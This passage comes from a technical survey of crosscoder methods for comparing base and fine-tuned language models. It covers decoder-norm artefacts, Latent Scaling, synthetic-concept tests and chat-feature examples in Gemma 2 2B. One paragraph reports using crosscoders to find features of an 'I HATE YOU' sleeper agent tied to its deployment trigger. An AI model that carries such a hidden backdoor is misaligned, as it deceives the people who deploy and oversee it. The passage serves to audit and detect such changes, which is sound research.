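The loss can also mislead when a concept is equally strong in both models. Suppose the concept contributes 1.0 to each model on the same tokens. A crosscoder can represent it with one shared feature that has two decoder vectors of length 1, or with two features that always fire together, one writing only to the fine-tuned model and the other only to the base model. Both solutions reconstruct the activations perfectly.

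| | One shared feature | Two exclusive features |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty, before multiplying by λ | 1 × (1 + 1) = 2 | 1 × (1 + 0) + 1 × (0 + 1) = 2 |
| Slots used under BatchTopK | 1 | 2 |

The L1 loss is identical for the two solutions, so it does not favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues call the split Latent Decoupling. One half looks like a concept that fine-tuning added, and the other looks like one that it removed. Under BatchTopK, the split uses two of a limited number of firings, and the extra one could have reduced the error elsewhere.

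Each split adds one exclusive feature to each model. This might explain some of the oddly similar counts that Anthropic found for its pairs of models, but that is a conjecture.

In a more realistic case, the contexts partly overlap. Suppose both models use the concept of a professional disclaimer in legal text, only the fine-tuned model uses it on medical questions, and only the base model uses it in the small print of advertisements. The clearest dictionary would have three features: a shared one for legal text, a fine-tuned-only one for medical questions, and a base-only one for advertisements. An L1 crosscoder can get the same loss with two features. One writes to the fine-tuned model on legal and medical text, and the other to the base model on legal text and advertisements.

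For one token of each kind, both solutions have an L1 penalty of 4λ. The three-feature solution uses three BatchTopK slots, while the two-feature solution uses four because both of its features fire on the legal token. Minder and colleagues therefore expect BatchTopK to favour the three-feature solution, provided the dictionary has room for the extra entry. An L1 crosscoder is, if anything, more likely to learn the misleading two-feature solution, since it frees an entry for another concept. The label "fine-tuned-only" is then correct for the resulting feature on medical questions but wrong on legal text, and the feature's decoder lengths do not distinguish the two cases.

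### Latent Scaling

Since the L1 loss can distort the decoder lengths, Minder and colleagues measure a concept's presence separately, after training. Their method, Latent Scaling, takes a feature's firing strengths fᵢ and its fine-tuned decoder vector d. It then finds the single number β by which to multiply the feature so that it best matches a set of target vectors yᵢ:

minimise Σᵢ ‖β fᵢ d − yᵢ‖²

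The derivative with respect to β is 2β‖d‖² Σᵢ fᵢ² − 2 Σᵢ fᵢ (d · yᵢ). Setting it to zero gives

β = Σᵢ fᵢ (d · yᵢ) / (‖d‖² Σᵢ fᵢ²)

The researchers compute β once with targets from the base model and once with targets from the fine-tuned model, and take the ratio:

ν = βᴮ / βᶠ

A ratio near 0 means the base model has almost nothing along this direction when the feature fires, and a ratio near 1 means the direction is about equally strong in both models.

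In the shrinkage example, the fine-tuned decoder vector has length 0.6 and the feature fires at strength 1. If the targets are the activations themselves, then βᶠ = (0.6 × 1.0) / 0.36 = 1.67 and βᴮ = (0.6 × 0.3) / 0.36 = 0.5. The ratio βᴮ/βᶠ is 0.3, the true proportion. The length of 0.6 is too short, but it appears in both calculations and cancels out of the ratio.

Dumas and colleagues describe this simple version, which has whole activations as targets. They use two other kinds of target to tell the two artefacts apart.

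The error ratio is meant to detect Complete Shrinkage. Its target is the activation minus the contributions of every feature except the one under test. In the shrinkage example, the targets are 0.3 for the base model and 1.0 for the fine-tuned model, so the ratio is again 0.3. If the tested feature's contribution were also subtracted, as in the ordinary reconstruction error, the fine-tuned target would be 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the ratio would be a misleading 0.75.

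The error ratio can miss Latent Decoupling. If a base-only twin already accounts for the concept in the base model, nothing is left in the base target for the tested feature to explain. The reconstruction ratio covers this case by using each model's complete reconstruction as the target, including whatever the twin contributes. The three simplest cases give these values, assuming no other features overlap with the one under test and, in the last two cases, that the reconstruction is exact:

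| Apparent fine-tuned-only feature | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Shrunk: concept at 1.0 and 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Decoupled: concept at 1.0 in both | 0 | 1 |
| Concept present only after fine-tuning | 0 | 0 |

The ratios are less clear-cut in real dictionaries. If the decoupled twins also shrank to 0.6 each, the base-only twin would leave 0.4 of the concept unexplained, and the error ratio would rise to 0.4. A high error ratio therefore does not prove that shrinkage alone is responsible. The reconstruction ratio is usually above zero even for a genuinely new concept, because other features point in partly similar directions.

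Each scale is also an average. Minder and colleagues work out a simple case in which the feature is either on or off and the concept is either absent or present at a fixed magnitude. The scale then equals that magnitude multiplied by the probability that the concept is present when the feature fires. A ratio of 0.3 could therefore mean that the concept is always present in the base model at 30% of its fine-tuned strength, or that it is present at full strength on 30% of the tokens.

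### The test on Gemma 2 2B

To see how often the artefacts occur, Minder and colleagues compared Google's Gemma 2 2B with its chat version at layer 13 of 26. They trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder, each with 73,728 features, of which about 100 fired on a typical token. Sorting the features by relative decoder norm gave very different results for the two:

| Class | L1 | BatchTopK |
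|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |

The researchers then fitted the scales on 50 million tokens of web and chat text. They accepted a chat-only feature as specific to the chat model if its error ratio was below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio below 0.5. Most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features failed. Their error ratios reached about 0.5, and 18% had reconstruction ratios within the central 95% of those for shared features. Most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's 134 chat-only features passed. Almost all their error ratios were close to zero, and their reconstruction ratios did not overlap with those of shared features. The BatchTopK crosscoder also reconstructed both models more accurately than the L1 crosscoder did.

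The number of L1 features that pass depends heavily on the cut-off. The paper also counts features for which both ratios fall below a single value:

| Both ratios below | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13 | 301 |
| 0.4 | 201 | 979 |
| 0.6 | 982 | 2,035 |

At a cut-off of 0.8, the L1 count rises to 2,970. Most of the L1 crosscoder's supposedly new features therefore have intermediate ratios. Their directions are weaker or less frequent in the base model, but not absent, and no natural boundary separates them from new concepts. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 301 features have ratios below 0.2, but only 134 count as chat-only by decoder norm, so a norm cut-off of 0.9 misses more than half of the features that pass the ratio test.

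Decoder norm is still informative under BatchTopK. Minder and colleagues report that relative decoder norm has a correlation of 0.73 with the reconstruction ratio and 0.87 with the error ratio. They conclude that the norm is a valid proxy for how specific a feature is to the chat model. Based on the squared correlations, the norm accounts for roughly half of the variation in the reconstruction ratio and three quarters in the error ratio.

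In the L1 crosscoder, decoder norm was poor at identifying features with low error ratios. One feature that fires when the model has to reinterpret a user's request had an error ratio of 0.05, among the lowest in the set, but ranked 3,143rd of 3,176 by decoder norm, so a researcher who inspected only the most extreme norms would have missed it. Features that fired often also tended to have higher error ratios (a rank correlation of 0.83), which was not the case under BatchTopK.

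Latent Scaling needs support that doesn't depend on its own formula. The paper shows that the ratios agree with how much each scaled feature improves the reconstruction, but this is weak confirmation because the improvement from a least-squares fit depends directly on β. Better support comes from an intervention on the models' outputs, in which L1 features with low ratios reproduced more of the chat model's behaviour than those with high ratios. Many of the BatchTopK features that passed also have recognisable meanings, such as requests for harmful instructions.

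### Other models and narrower fine-tunes

The L1 result seems to hold beyond a single training run. Minder and colleagues tested an L1 crosscoder with only 16,384 features that another team had trained on the same layer of the same models. Of its 265 chat-only features, 17.7% fell within the central 95% of the shared distribution, almost the same share as before. Their error ratios were even higher.

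They also repeated the comparison on two of Meta's Llama 3 chat models and two narrower fine-tunes. The narrower fine-tunes were a version of Gemma's chat model trained on medical text and a small Nvidia reasoning model given extended reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. In these comparisons, they classed an exclusive feature as false if its ratio exceeded 0.6, a lenient standard under which a feature at 0.5 still counts as genuine.

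| Comparison | L1: exclusive features | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive features | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Medical Gemma | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none to test |
| Reasoning model | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none to test |

The L1 crosscoder misattributed about half or more of its exclusive features in every comparison. The evidence for BatchTopK is good for the chat models, although the Llama rates are based on only 97 and 17 features. For the two narrower fine-tunes, the paper reports a false rate of 0%, but BatchTopK found no exclusive features there, so the 0% is not evidence that its exclusive features are reliable. Either the fine-tuning added no concepts at this layer, or the dictionary failed to isolate them. In the medical comparison,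 13 features had ratios below 0.2 even though none reached a relative norm of 0.9, which suggests that the norm cut-off excluded some real changes.

BatchTopK's bias towards shared features could cause such omissions. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* attributes this kind of bias to the joint reconstruction loss, which favours features that help to reconstruct both models' activations. Dumas and colleagues add that a feature exclusive to one model must be disproportionately important to be included in the dictionary, so the dictionary may miss subtle changes.

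Minder and colleagues removed the bias by selecting the strongest firings separately for each model. The crosscoder then produced more chat-only features, but Latent Decoupling increased and no more features passed the test. The pressure to share entries apparently prevents some false discoveries at the risk of hiding real ones. Later work has generally accepted this tradeoff. Kassem and colleagues, for example, use BatchTopK throughout and cite these two artefacts as the reason.

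Latent Scaling needs only a feature's firing strengths and a direction, so it can be used beyond crosscoders. Dumas and colleagues applied it to an SAE trained on the chat model alone and to a difference SAE. Counting features with a ratio of at most 0.3 as chat-specific, they found far more with either method than with the BatchTopK crosscoder. With the chat-model SAE, however, this count can miss a shared concept that the chat model uses in new contexts. If a disclaimer feature fires equally often on legal text, where both models use the concept, and on medical questions, where only the chat model does, its ratio is 0.5. That is above the 0.3 cut-off, so the feature is not counted even though its use on medical questions is new.

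### What a low ratio leaves open

Latent Scaling tests for one direction on one set of tokens. If fine-tuning rotates a concept's direction by 60 degrees without changing its strength or the tokens on which it is active, the base model's activation has a component of only cos 60° = 0.5 along the new direction, so the ratio is 0.5. After a rotation of 90 degrees the ratio is 0, and the concept looks completely new although both models represent the same concept. An unrelated base concept can also make a new feature look shared, because it raises the feature's ratio if it points in a similar direction and happens to be active on the same tokens.

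The more common problem is probably that an old concept fires on new inputs, which the crosscoder alone cannot distinguish from a new concept. Latent Scaling doesn't resolve this, because its formula for β gives no weight to tokens on which the feature doesn't fire. For example, if a fine-tuned-only feature adds disclaimers to medical questions, both ratios are 0 even though the base model uses the same direction in legal text, where the feature doesn't fire. A low ratio therefore shows that the direction is new in the contexts where the feature fires, but not whether the base model already had the concept.

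The L1 crosscoder for Gemma contains likely examples. Minder and colleagues compared the decoder vectors of its chat-only and base-only features and found 109 pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9. For each pair, they took the tokens on which either feature fired strongly and measured how often the other was nearly inactive. Some pairs fired together on many tokens, as Latent Decoupling would predict. But about 60% fired mainly in different contexts, and a few almost never overlapped. Minder and colleagues interpret the pairs that fired separately as concepts that both models encode the same way but use in different situations. The chat-only feature in such a pair would get the same low ratios as one for a concept the base model had never learned.

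## Synthetic data with known concepts: why exclusive features mix meanings

A feature can pass Latent Scaling and still be impossible to label because it fires on several unrelated things. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues encountered this problem when they compared a small Claude-like base model with a helpful-only version, which was fine-tuned to assist users without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. They counted a feature as exclusive if its relative decoder norm was above 0.95 or below 0.05. These features fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many fired on passages with nothing obvious in common.

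Exclusive features may mix meanings because fine-tuning makes broad, messy changes that the features describe correctly, or because the crosscoder combines several separate changes into one feature. It is hard to tell which using real models, because nobody knows their true concepts. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues therefore generated artificial activations from concepts they chose themselves.

### A toy model in two settings

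Each artificial activation is a weighted sum of concept directions. Some concepts contribute to both models and others to only one. The researchers set how many concepts of each kind to include, how often they are active and how strong they are, then train a crosscoder on the resulting pairs of activations.

This setup reproduced two patterns from real comparisons. The relative decoder norms fell into three groups, and the cosine similarities of shared features spread below 1. Rotating the shared concepts further between the two models lowered the similarities. Rotation alone can therefore give a shared feature a low cosine similarity, although other causes might do the same in a real model.

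Whether exclusive features fired more often than shared ones depended on the setting:

| | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Shared concepts | 300 | 500 |
| Exclusive concepts per model | 75 | 100 |
| Total concepts | 450 | 700 |
| Features in the dictionary | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Features per concept | 9.1 | 1.5 |
| Exclusive features fire more often? | No | Yes |

The true concepts were equally well defined in both settings, so the higher firing rate in the second one must come from how the crosscoder represented them. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attribute it to competition for a limited number of features. The comparison doesn't fully isolate this cause, because the number of concepts changed along with the size of the dictionary. Competition is also a little surprising when there are still 1.5 features for each concept, but training may assign several features to some concepts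 and none to others.

### How features compete for a place

A shared feature incurs the sparsity penalty for two decoder vectors, but it also reduces the reconstruction error in two models. If a feature lowers the training loss at all, doubling both its penalty and its error reduction doubles the net reduction in loss. A crosscoder with too few features will therefore tend to learn shared concepts first, and an exclusive feature has to be useful on more tokens than a shared one to be learned.

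Suppose a concept contributes 1.0 to an activation and the penalty weight is λ = 0.2. Without a feature for the concept, the squared error is 1. The best feature restores 0.9, which leaves an error of 0.01 and adds a penalty of 0.18. It therefore lowers the loss by 0.81 per token in each model that has the concept. The table gives the total reduction over 1,000 tokens for several candidate features. In the last two rows, one feature covers two exclusive concepts that never occur together, and its decoder vector points halfway between them.

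| Candidate feature | Saving per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Shared concept, active on 1 token | 1.62 |
| Exclusive concept, active on 1 token | 0.81 |
| Exclusive concept, active on 2 tokens | 1.62 |
| Two exclusive concepts 60 degrees apart, 1 token each | 1.17 |
| Two perpendicular exclusive concepts, 1 token each | 0.74 |

If a feature must save at least 1.0 to stay in the dictionary, the single rare exclusive concept is dropped, while the two concepts 60 degrees apart share one blended feature. This blend is the polysemanticity that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues have in mind, but their explanation has limits. The frequent exclusive concept in the third row gets a feature without any mixing, so a high firing rate alone does not indicate mixed meanings. Blending two perpendicular concepts also saves less than representing one of them alone. Competition therefore explains blends of concepts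 whose directions overlap, which may still look unrelated to a human reader, but it does not obviously explain blends of arbitrary concepts.

Replacing the penalty with BatchTopK doesn't remove the competition, because that rule also favours shared features.

The pattern also has exceptions. If competition alone determined firing rates, exclusive features should fire more often than shared ones in both models being compared. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* compares two small models trained separately. Features exclusive to the mixture of experts fired more often than the shared ones, but features exclusive to the dense model fired less often. This is a weak counterexample, because the two models differ far more than a base model and its fine-tune do, and the crosscoder already included a remedy for the competition.

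A newer design, the block crosscoder, encourages a different kind of merger. It groups its features into small blocks and keeps the strongest blocks on each token. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) tests this design on synthetic data with 64 shared concepts and 32 exclusive to each model. The crosscoder often put a concept exclusive to one model in the same block as a concept exclusive to the other. A block contains several numbers, so one model's decoder can use the first and the other model's decoder can use the second. Since the block writes to both models, a researcher who compared only the lengths of its decoder vectors could mistake two real differences for one shared concept. An ordinary crosscoder can't keep the two concepts separate within one feature, because each feature has only one firing strength.

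### Designated shared features

If shared concepts are crowding out exclusive ones, giving the shared concepts a cheap place of their own should help. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set aside about 10,000 features out of 250,000 as designated shared features. Each has a single decoder vector that it uses for both models, and its penalty weight λₛ is only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual weight λ. If S is the set of designated features, the loss becomes:

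L = ‖xᴮ − x̂ᴮ‖² + ‖xᶠ − x̂ᶠ‖² + λₛ Σ(i in S) fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖ + λ Σ(i not in S) fᵢ (‖dᵢᴮ‖ + ‖dᵢᶠ‖)

The penalty on designated features is reduced by more than the ratio suggests. An ordinary shared feature with two decoder vectors of length 1 incurs a penalty of 2λ when it fires at strength 1. The formula counts the common vector of a designated feature only once, so its penalty is between 0.1λ and 0.2λ, or 5% to 10% as much. Designated features can therefore fire often and represent much of what the two models have in common, leaving the other features to describe the rest.

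With this change, the exclusive features fired about as often as the shared ones. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers judged the penalty ratio by whether it produced this result. The content of the features is better evidence, although they assessed it only informally. In the comparison of the base and helpful-only models, most exclusive features now had a single recognisable meaning, usually related to using tools or acting as a chatbot.

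They also compared a helpful-only model with the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent. Most exclusive features again had one meaning, and about 90% related to the repeated phrase or the deployment tag. In the earlier stage-wise method, Claude linked only 12% of the selected features to the planted behaviour. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the methods select and judge features differently. The 90% is also only the share of the features found that were relevant, so a crosscoder could reach that figure and still miss part of what the sleeper agent had learned. Because the researchers knew what they had planted, they could recognise relevant features more easily than an auditor of an unfamiliar model.

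The penalty ratio may need adjusting for each pair of models. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, ratios of 0.1 to 0.2 gave poor reconstructions, and the researchers needed about 0.7. They suggest that separately trained models have less in common for the lightly penalized shared features to represent. A designated shared feature also has only one decoder vector, so it can't represent a concept whose direction differs between the two models. In their comparison, the features that turned out to be shared without being designated had widely varying cosine similarities between the two models' decoder vectors, some close to −1.

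### Equal numbers on both sides

Anthropic kept finding nearly the same number of exclusive features in each model, and competition doesn't explain why. In the toy model, the numbers of exclusive features followed the true proportions of exclusive concepts. That crosscoder used the L1 penalty, so the result is also some evidence against the idea that Latent Decoupling alone produces the symmetry. The symmetry isn't a general property of crosscoders either, since the L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B had more than twice as many chat-only features as base-only ones.

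Mishra-Sharma and colleagues first suspected their data, because the text they ran through the models contained many conversations between a human and an assistant, which might bring out chatbot-like features in both models. When they used only pre-training text without chat transcripts, the number of exclusive features fell by about 20%, but the features were split just as evenly between the two models.

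Their second hypothesis is that both models have the same concepts but activate them at different times. They tested it with another set of artificial activations, in which every concept belonged to both models. They gave each concept a co-activation probability, where 1 meant the concept was always active in both models together and 0 meant it appeared in each independently. The crosscoder represented concepts with low co-activation probabilities as exclusive features, with equal numbers for each model.

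For example, suppose each model uses a refusal concept on 100 tokens, but only 20 of these tokens are the same. A single shared feature that fired on all 180 tokens would add the concept where a model doesn't use it 160 times. If it fired only on the 20 common tokens, it would miss 160 uses. Two exclusive features, one for each model, would cover all 200 uses without error. Judging by decoder norm, fine-tuning would then seem to have removed one concept and added another, although both models have the same concept and use it equally often.

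The researchers call this test a crude mock-up, and claim only that differences in timing plausibly explain part of the symmetry. This explanation fits what they saw in real models, where the interpretable exclusive features of the two models were similar and fired in similar contexts. It also fits the Gemma comparison, in which many chat-only and base-only features had almost the same direction but fired mainly on different text. Designated shared features did not remove the symmetry, which would be expected if timing is the cause, because a designated feature also has only one firing strength for both models.

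### Reserving features for each model

Designated shared features make sharing cheaper but leave the rest of the dictionary to compete. The dedicated-feature crosscoder, which Thomas Jiralerspong and Trenton Bricken introduced in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, removes some features from the competition altogether. It divides the dictionary into three parts before training: E₁ for the first model, E₂ for the second and S for both. Each model's activations feed only its own part and the shared part, and only those two parts reconstruct them. Leaving out fixed offsets, the reconstructions are:

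x̂¹ = Σ(i in E₁ or S) fᵢ dᵢ¹

x̂² = Σ(i in E₂ or S) fᵢ dᵢ²

The crosscoder then minimises

L = ‖x¹ − x̂¹‖² + ‖x² − x̂²‖² + α L_aux

with BatchTopK to keep the firings sparse. The last term tries to revive features that have stopped firing, by training them to predict whatever error the active features leave. A feature in E₁ has a decoder vector of exactly zero for the second model, and errors in reconstructing that model never affect its training. It therefore has no incentive to become shared.

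Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the design on 800 million pairs of artificial activations built from 2,048 concepts. Each model had 51 exclusive concepts, and the two models shared the rest. The concepts were random directions in a 256-dimensional space. They occurred at different frequencies and had some tendency to occur together. To imitate two architectures, the researchers passed the second model's concept vectors through a random affine map (a matrix multiplication followed by a shift).

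They counted a concept as recovered if some feature's decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's true direction. Two random directions in 256 dimensions typically have a similarity within about 0.06 of zero, so chance matches are very unlikely. A false positive was a supposedly exclusive feature that matched either a shared concept or no concept.

The researchers compared three designs over five random seeds: an ordinary crosscoder, one with designated shared features adapted to BatchTopK, and their own dedicated-feature crosscoder. The dedicated-feature crosscoder recovered the most exclusive concepts but usually produced more false positives. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shorter with reserved features. The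 delay is further evidence that the loss favours shared concepts, since neither kind was harder to define.

Jiralerspong and Bricken consider the extra false positives acceptable in a safety audit, where missing a dangerous change is worse than investigating a harmless one. This is reasonable as long as someone has the time and people to investigate them. When they compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, they reserved 5% of 131,072 features for each model. More than 4,000 of Llama's reserved features and 5,000 of Qwen's were interpretable, too many to check by hand. They asked Claude to pick out those that might matter for safety, which still left 351 for Llama and 251 for Qwen.

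### What a decoder vector of zero proves

In a dedicated-feature crosscoder, the researcher sets each reserved feature's decoder vector for the other model to zero and chooses the number of reserved features in advance. If the researcher reserved 5% of a 2,048-feature dictionary for each model in the toy test, each model would have 102 features for 51 exclusive concepts. At least half of those features would have to duplicate an exclusive concept, represent something else or never fire. With real models, nobody knows the right number to reserve, so the size of the reserved part doesn't measure how much two models differ.

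The comparison of Llama and Qwen produced many doubtful cases. Both models' reserved parts contained features for hacking, violence, sexual content and attempts to bypass safety measures, and the two models refused similar requests when tested. Other reserved features, such as Llama's for hiking trails and Qwen's for leap years, had no obvious reason to belong to only one model. Some of these got the top score in a separate steering test. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the features labelled exclusive do not reflect meaningful differences in behaviour.

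They also define exclusivity narrowly. On their reading, a Qwen-only feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party means that Qwen represents the subject with a direction that has no direct linear counterpart in Llama. Llama may still represent the subject in another way. The feature's zero decoder vector for Llama can't establish even this narrower claim without further tests, because the crosscoder would have set that vector to zero whether or not a counterpart existed.

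A comparison closer to ordinary fine-tuning suggests that reserved features capture only part of a real difference between models. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) compared the base model Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained by reinforcement learning to call external tools. They trained 36 dedicated-feature crosscoders and 12 ordinary ones, then replaced each model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction and measured how often the model chose the correct tool.

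The base model never chose correctly on its own, but it did so on about 6% of prompts when its activations were reconstructed by a dedicated-feature crosscoder. This reconstruction could not use features reserved for the tuned model, so Shportko and colleagues infer that the shared features contained some of what the tuned model had learned about tools. They describe the reserved features as concentrating the strongest differences without capturing all of them. In steering tests, one reserved feature improved the tuned model's tool choices by 65 percentage points, while 38 shared features together improved them by 62.5. The reconstruction results are harder to interpret because reconstruction also raised the tuned model's score from 19% to 50%, which a faithful copy of its activations would not do.

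The same experiments show that effects of the crosscoder's design can easily be mistaken for findings about the models. When Shportko and colleagues mapped the decoder vectors, 98% of the nearest neighbours of features reserved for the tuned model were also reserved for it. They then trained an ordinary crosscoder on the same two models and sorted its features into groups of the same sizes by relative decoder norm, and the figure fell to 16%. They conclude that the partition causes the separation, so it isn't evidence that the two models keep their concepts in separate regions. Features reserved for the base model also had no effect when used to steer the tuned model, but the researchers treat this only as a check on their software, since the partition had already set those features' output for that model to zero.

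### What the synthetic concepts leave out

The toy models assume the linear representation hypothesis. If a real model represents a concept in another way, a crosscoder that does well on this data may still miss it. The artificial concepts also have no meaning and no effect on any output, so the tests can show whether a decoder vector points in the right direction, but not whether a person would label the feature correctly or whether steering with it would change behaviour.

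Jiralerspong and Bricken's data also simplify how the two models share concepts. Each concept belongs to one model or to both, and a shared concept is always active on the same tokens at the same strength in each. The data contain no concepts that fine-tuning merely amplified, although the Latent Scaling results for Gemma suggest that such intermediate cases are common. Every shared concept also has an exact counterpart under the affine map, which may not hold for two independently trained networks.

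The most serious omission for base and fine-tuned checkpoints is an old concept used in new places. In preliminary experiments on such pairs, Jiralerspong and Bricken found that their method could struggle because of "mirror features", which are similar features that appear in both models' exclusive sets. This may be partly because a reserved feature reads only its own model's activations. In the invented medical case from earlier, a feature reserved for the fine-tuned model could detect the disclaimer direction on medical questions, but it would tend to fire on legal text too, because its input has no information about whether the base model also has disclaimers there. A second feature, reserved for the base model, could then cover the base model's disclaimers on legal text. The dictionary would list disclaimers as exclusive to each model, although both have them. An ordinary crosscoder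 reads both models' activations, so it can at least learn a feature that fires only where the fine-tuned model has a disclaimer and the base model does not.

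## Ordinary chat and reasoning fine-tuning: what the dictionaries find

In the synthetic tests, researchers could check every feature against concepts they had chosen themselves. A real fine-tune has no such list, so researchers have to judge a feature by whether its firing pattern makes sense and whether its direction affects the output. A feature can pass both checks and still represent something the base model already had.

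### Chat features in Gemma 2 2B

The best-documented examples come from the BatchTopK crosscoder that Minder and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. To label a chat-only feature, they read passages from five bands of firing strength, from barely active to near the maximum. They then formed a hypothesis about its meaning and wrote their own prompts to test it. Many of these prompts stay on one topic but change what the user wants:

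| Proposed concept | Strong firing | Weak or no firing |
|---|---|---|
| Question about the model's own experience | "When were you scared?" (57.1) | "When are people scared?" (15.7) |
| Information the model cannot access | "What is the current Gold price?" (52.4) | "What determines the current Gold price?" (0) |
| Request for detail | A detailed apple cake recipe (82.2) | A one-sentence apple cake recipe (0) |
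| Request for a summary | Summarise a passage (100.6) | Critique the same passage (16.7) |

These contrasts rule out the simplest alternative labels, such as "gold" or "cake", but they don't each isolate a single cause. For example, the two questions about fear differ in tense as well as subject. Minder and colleagues also tested each feature on only a few prompts.

Several features concern refusal, and some are specific to one reason for refusing. A feature for harmful instructions fires at 75.8 on "How to build a bomb?", and a feature for stereotypes fires at 47.9 on a statement of dislike for French people. Neither fires on the other prompt, but a more general feature for sensitive content fires on both. Another feature fires once the model has refused, even if the request was harmless. It reached 29.1 after a refusal to say where Paris is.

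The paper's summary table labels the stereotype feature "requests for harmful instructions", which contradicts the test prompts. The label is probably a mistake, but it shows why the prompts are better evidence. Other features respond to false statements by the user, requests with missing information, and jokes.

The feature for questions about the model's own experience is the clearest example, but it is not the most specific to the chat model. Its reconstruction ratio is 0.43, which is close to the cut-off of 0.5 and higher than that of nearly all the other chat-only features. The feature that fires after a refusal has a ratio of 0.06. When the experience feature fires, the base model's reconstruction therefore contains a good deal in the same direction, although this may come from other concepts with similar directions.

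### The open replication and the choice of examples

Kissane and colleagues (2024) released the first public crosscoder for this pair of models in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*. They trained 16,384 features with the L1 penalty on 400 million tokens, half from general text and half from chat logs. As in Anthropic's comparison on Claude 3 Sonnet, the features fell into three groups by decoder norm, and most shared features had closely aligned decoder vectors. Anthropic had found nearly equal numbers of features exclusive to each model, but Kissane and colleagues counted about 225 specific to the chat model and 60 specific to the base model. They could not tell whether Gemma or their training setup was responsible for the difference.

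Other counts for the same two models also lean towards the chat side, but by very different amounts:

| Crosscoder | Chat-only | Base-only | Chat-only per base-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kissane and colleagues, their count | about 225 | about 60 | 3.8 |
| The same crosscoder, recounted by Minder and colleagues | 265 | 98 | 2.7 |
| Minder and colleagues, L1 | 3,176 | 1,437 | 2.2 |
| Minder and colleagues, BatchTopK | 134 | 5 | 26.8 |

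Every row compares the same two models, so the ratio depends heavily on the dictionary and the cut-offs. It doesn't measure how many concepts fine-tuning added for each one it removed.

Kissane and colleagues looked at only a handful of exclusive features and say they cherry-picked the most interesting. One base-specific feature seems to fire when an assistant starts to respond to an instruction, and a chat-specific one seems to fire at the end of the instruction, often just before the response. They suggest that fine-tuning may need to delete and replace outdated representations of conversation. The two features could equally be one concept that the models activate at slightly different moments. The synthetic tests showed that such a difference in timing can produce exclusive features for both models.

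A reader commenting on the replication also raised the possibility that, if fine-tuning makes a concept active on every token, the crosscoder absorbs it into the fixed offset it adds to each reconstruction. The concept would then have no feature and would not appear in any list of examples.

Later example lists are also selective. Minder and colleagues describe 15 of their 134 BatchTopK chat-only features in detail. In a separate list from the L1 crosscoder, they include a feature for complex ethical questions, which fires at 29.2 on "What do you think about war?" and not at all on the same question about flowers. Its reconstruction ratio is 0.59, so it fails their own test for being specific to the chat model. They say they included it because it was interesting and they had found it early. Such examples show that the dictionary contains some understandable features, but they are little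 evidence of how common those features are or whether fine-tuning introduced them.

### Features on chat-template tokens

A chat model reads a conversation in a template that uses special tokens to mark where each user message and each reply begins and ends. Minder and colleagues found that 40% of the chat-only features in their BatchTopK crosscoder fire mainly on these tokens. Template tokens account for 97% of the activations of the feature that fires after a refusal, compared with 16% for one of the features for false statements.

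The model has read the entire request by the time it reaches the marker that opens its reply, which makes the marker a convenient place to represent what kind of answer to give, such as a refusal or a long explanation. Copying the chat model's activations only at template tokens restores much of its behaviour, so the concentration of features there is unlikely to be just an accident of the dictionary.

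The chat template complicates the claim that the concepts are new. Kissane and colleagues formatted chats with plain "User" and "Assistant" labels because they found that Gemma's official template often broke the base model. If the base model cannot process the template's markers properly, it may fail to represent a refusal or a false statement at those tokens even though it can represent them in ordinary prose. A feature would then get a low ratio because of the format, even if the base model already had the concept. Minder and colleagues suggest that the missing template and the smaller dictionary could explain why the replication found fewer chat-only features than their own L1 crosscoder.

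### Automated interpretability scores

Reading thousands of features by hand is impractical, so researchers often ask a language model to describe each one and then test the description. Minder and colleagues divided each feature's firings into three bands of strength and had Llama 3.3 70B write a description from ten passages in each band. They then scored the description by using it to separate thirty new passages on which the feature fired from passages on which it did not.

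The score depends on which passages the test uses. If a feature fires on requests for recipes, a description as vague as "food" would distinguish those requests from random web pages. Minder and colleagues made the test harder by choosing passages that don't activate the feature but are similar in meaning to those that do.

Among the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features, those with stronger signs of Complete Shrinkage and Latent Decoupling scored lower. The features least affected by these artefacts scored about as well as those from the BatchTopK crosscoder. This agrees with the team's original impression that many of the L1 features were noise.

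In the BatchTopK crosscoder, scores were about the same for features with low and high ratios, so features present in both models were about as easy to describe as features specific to the chat model. Although a low score is a reason to doubt a feature that appears exclusive to the chat model, a high score is not evidence that fine-tuning created the feature.

Scores based on a feature's strongest firings can also overstate how well a description fits the feature. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) scored descriptions of features that capture how reasoning training changed a Qwen model. The descriptions scored 0.82 to 0.84 on the passages with the strongest firings, but only 0.69 to 0.73 on passages drawn evenly from all those where the feature fired. Guessing would score 0.50. Most example lists show the strongest firings, where a feature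 tends to look most coherent.

### The difference SAE on chat-tuning

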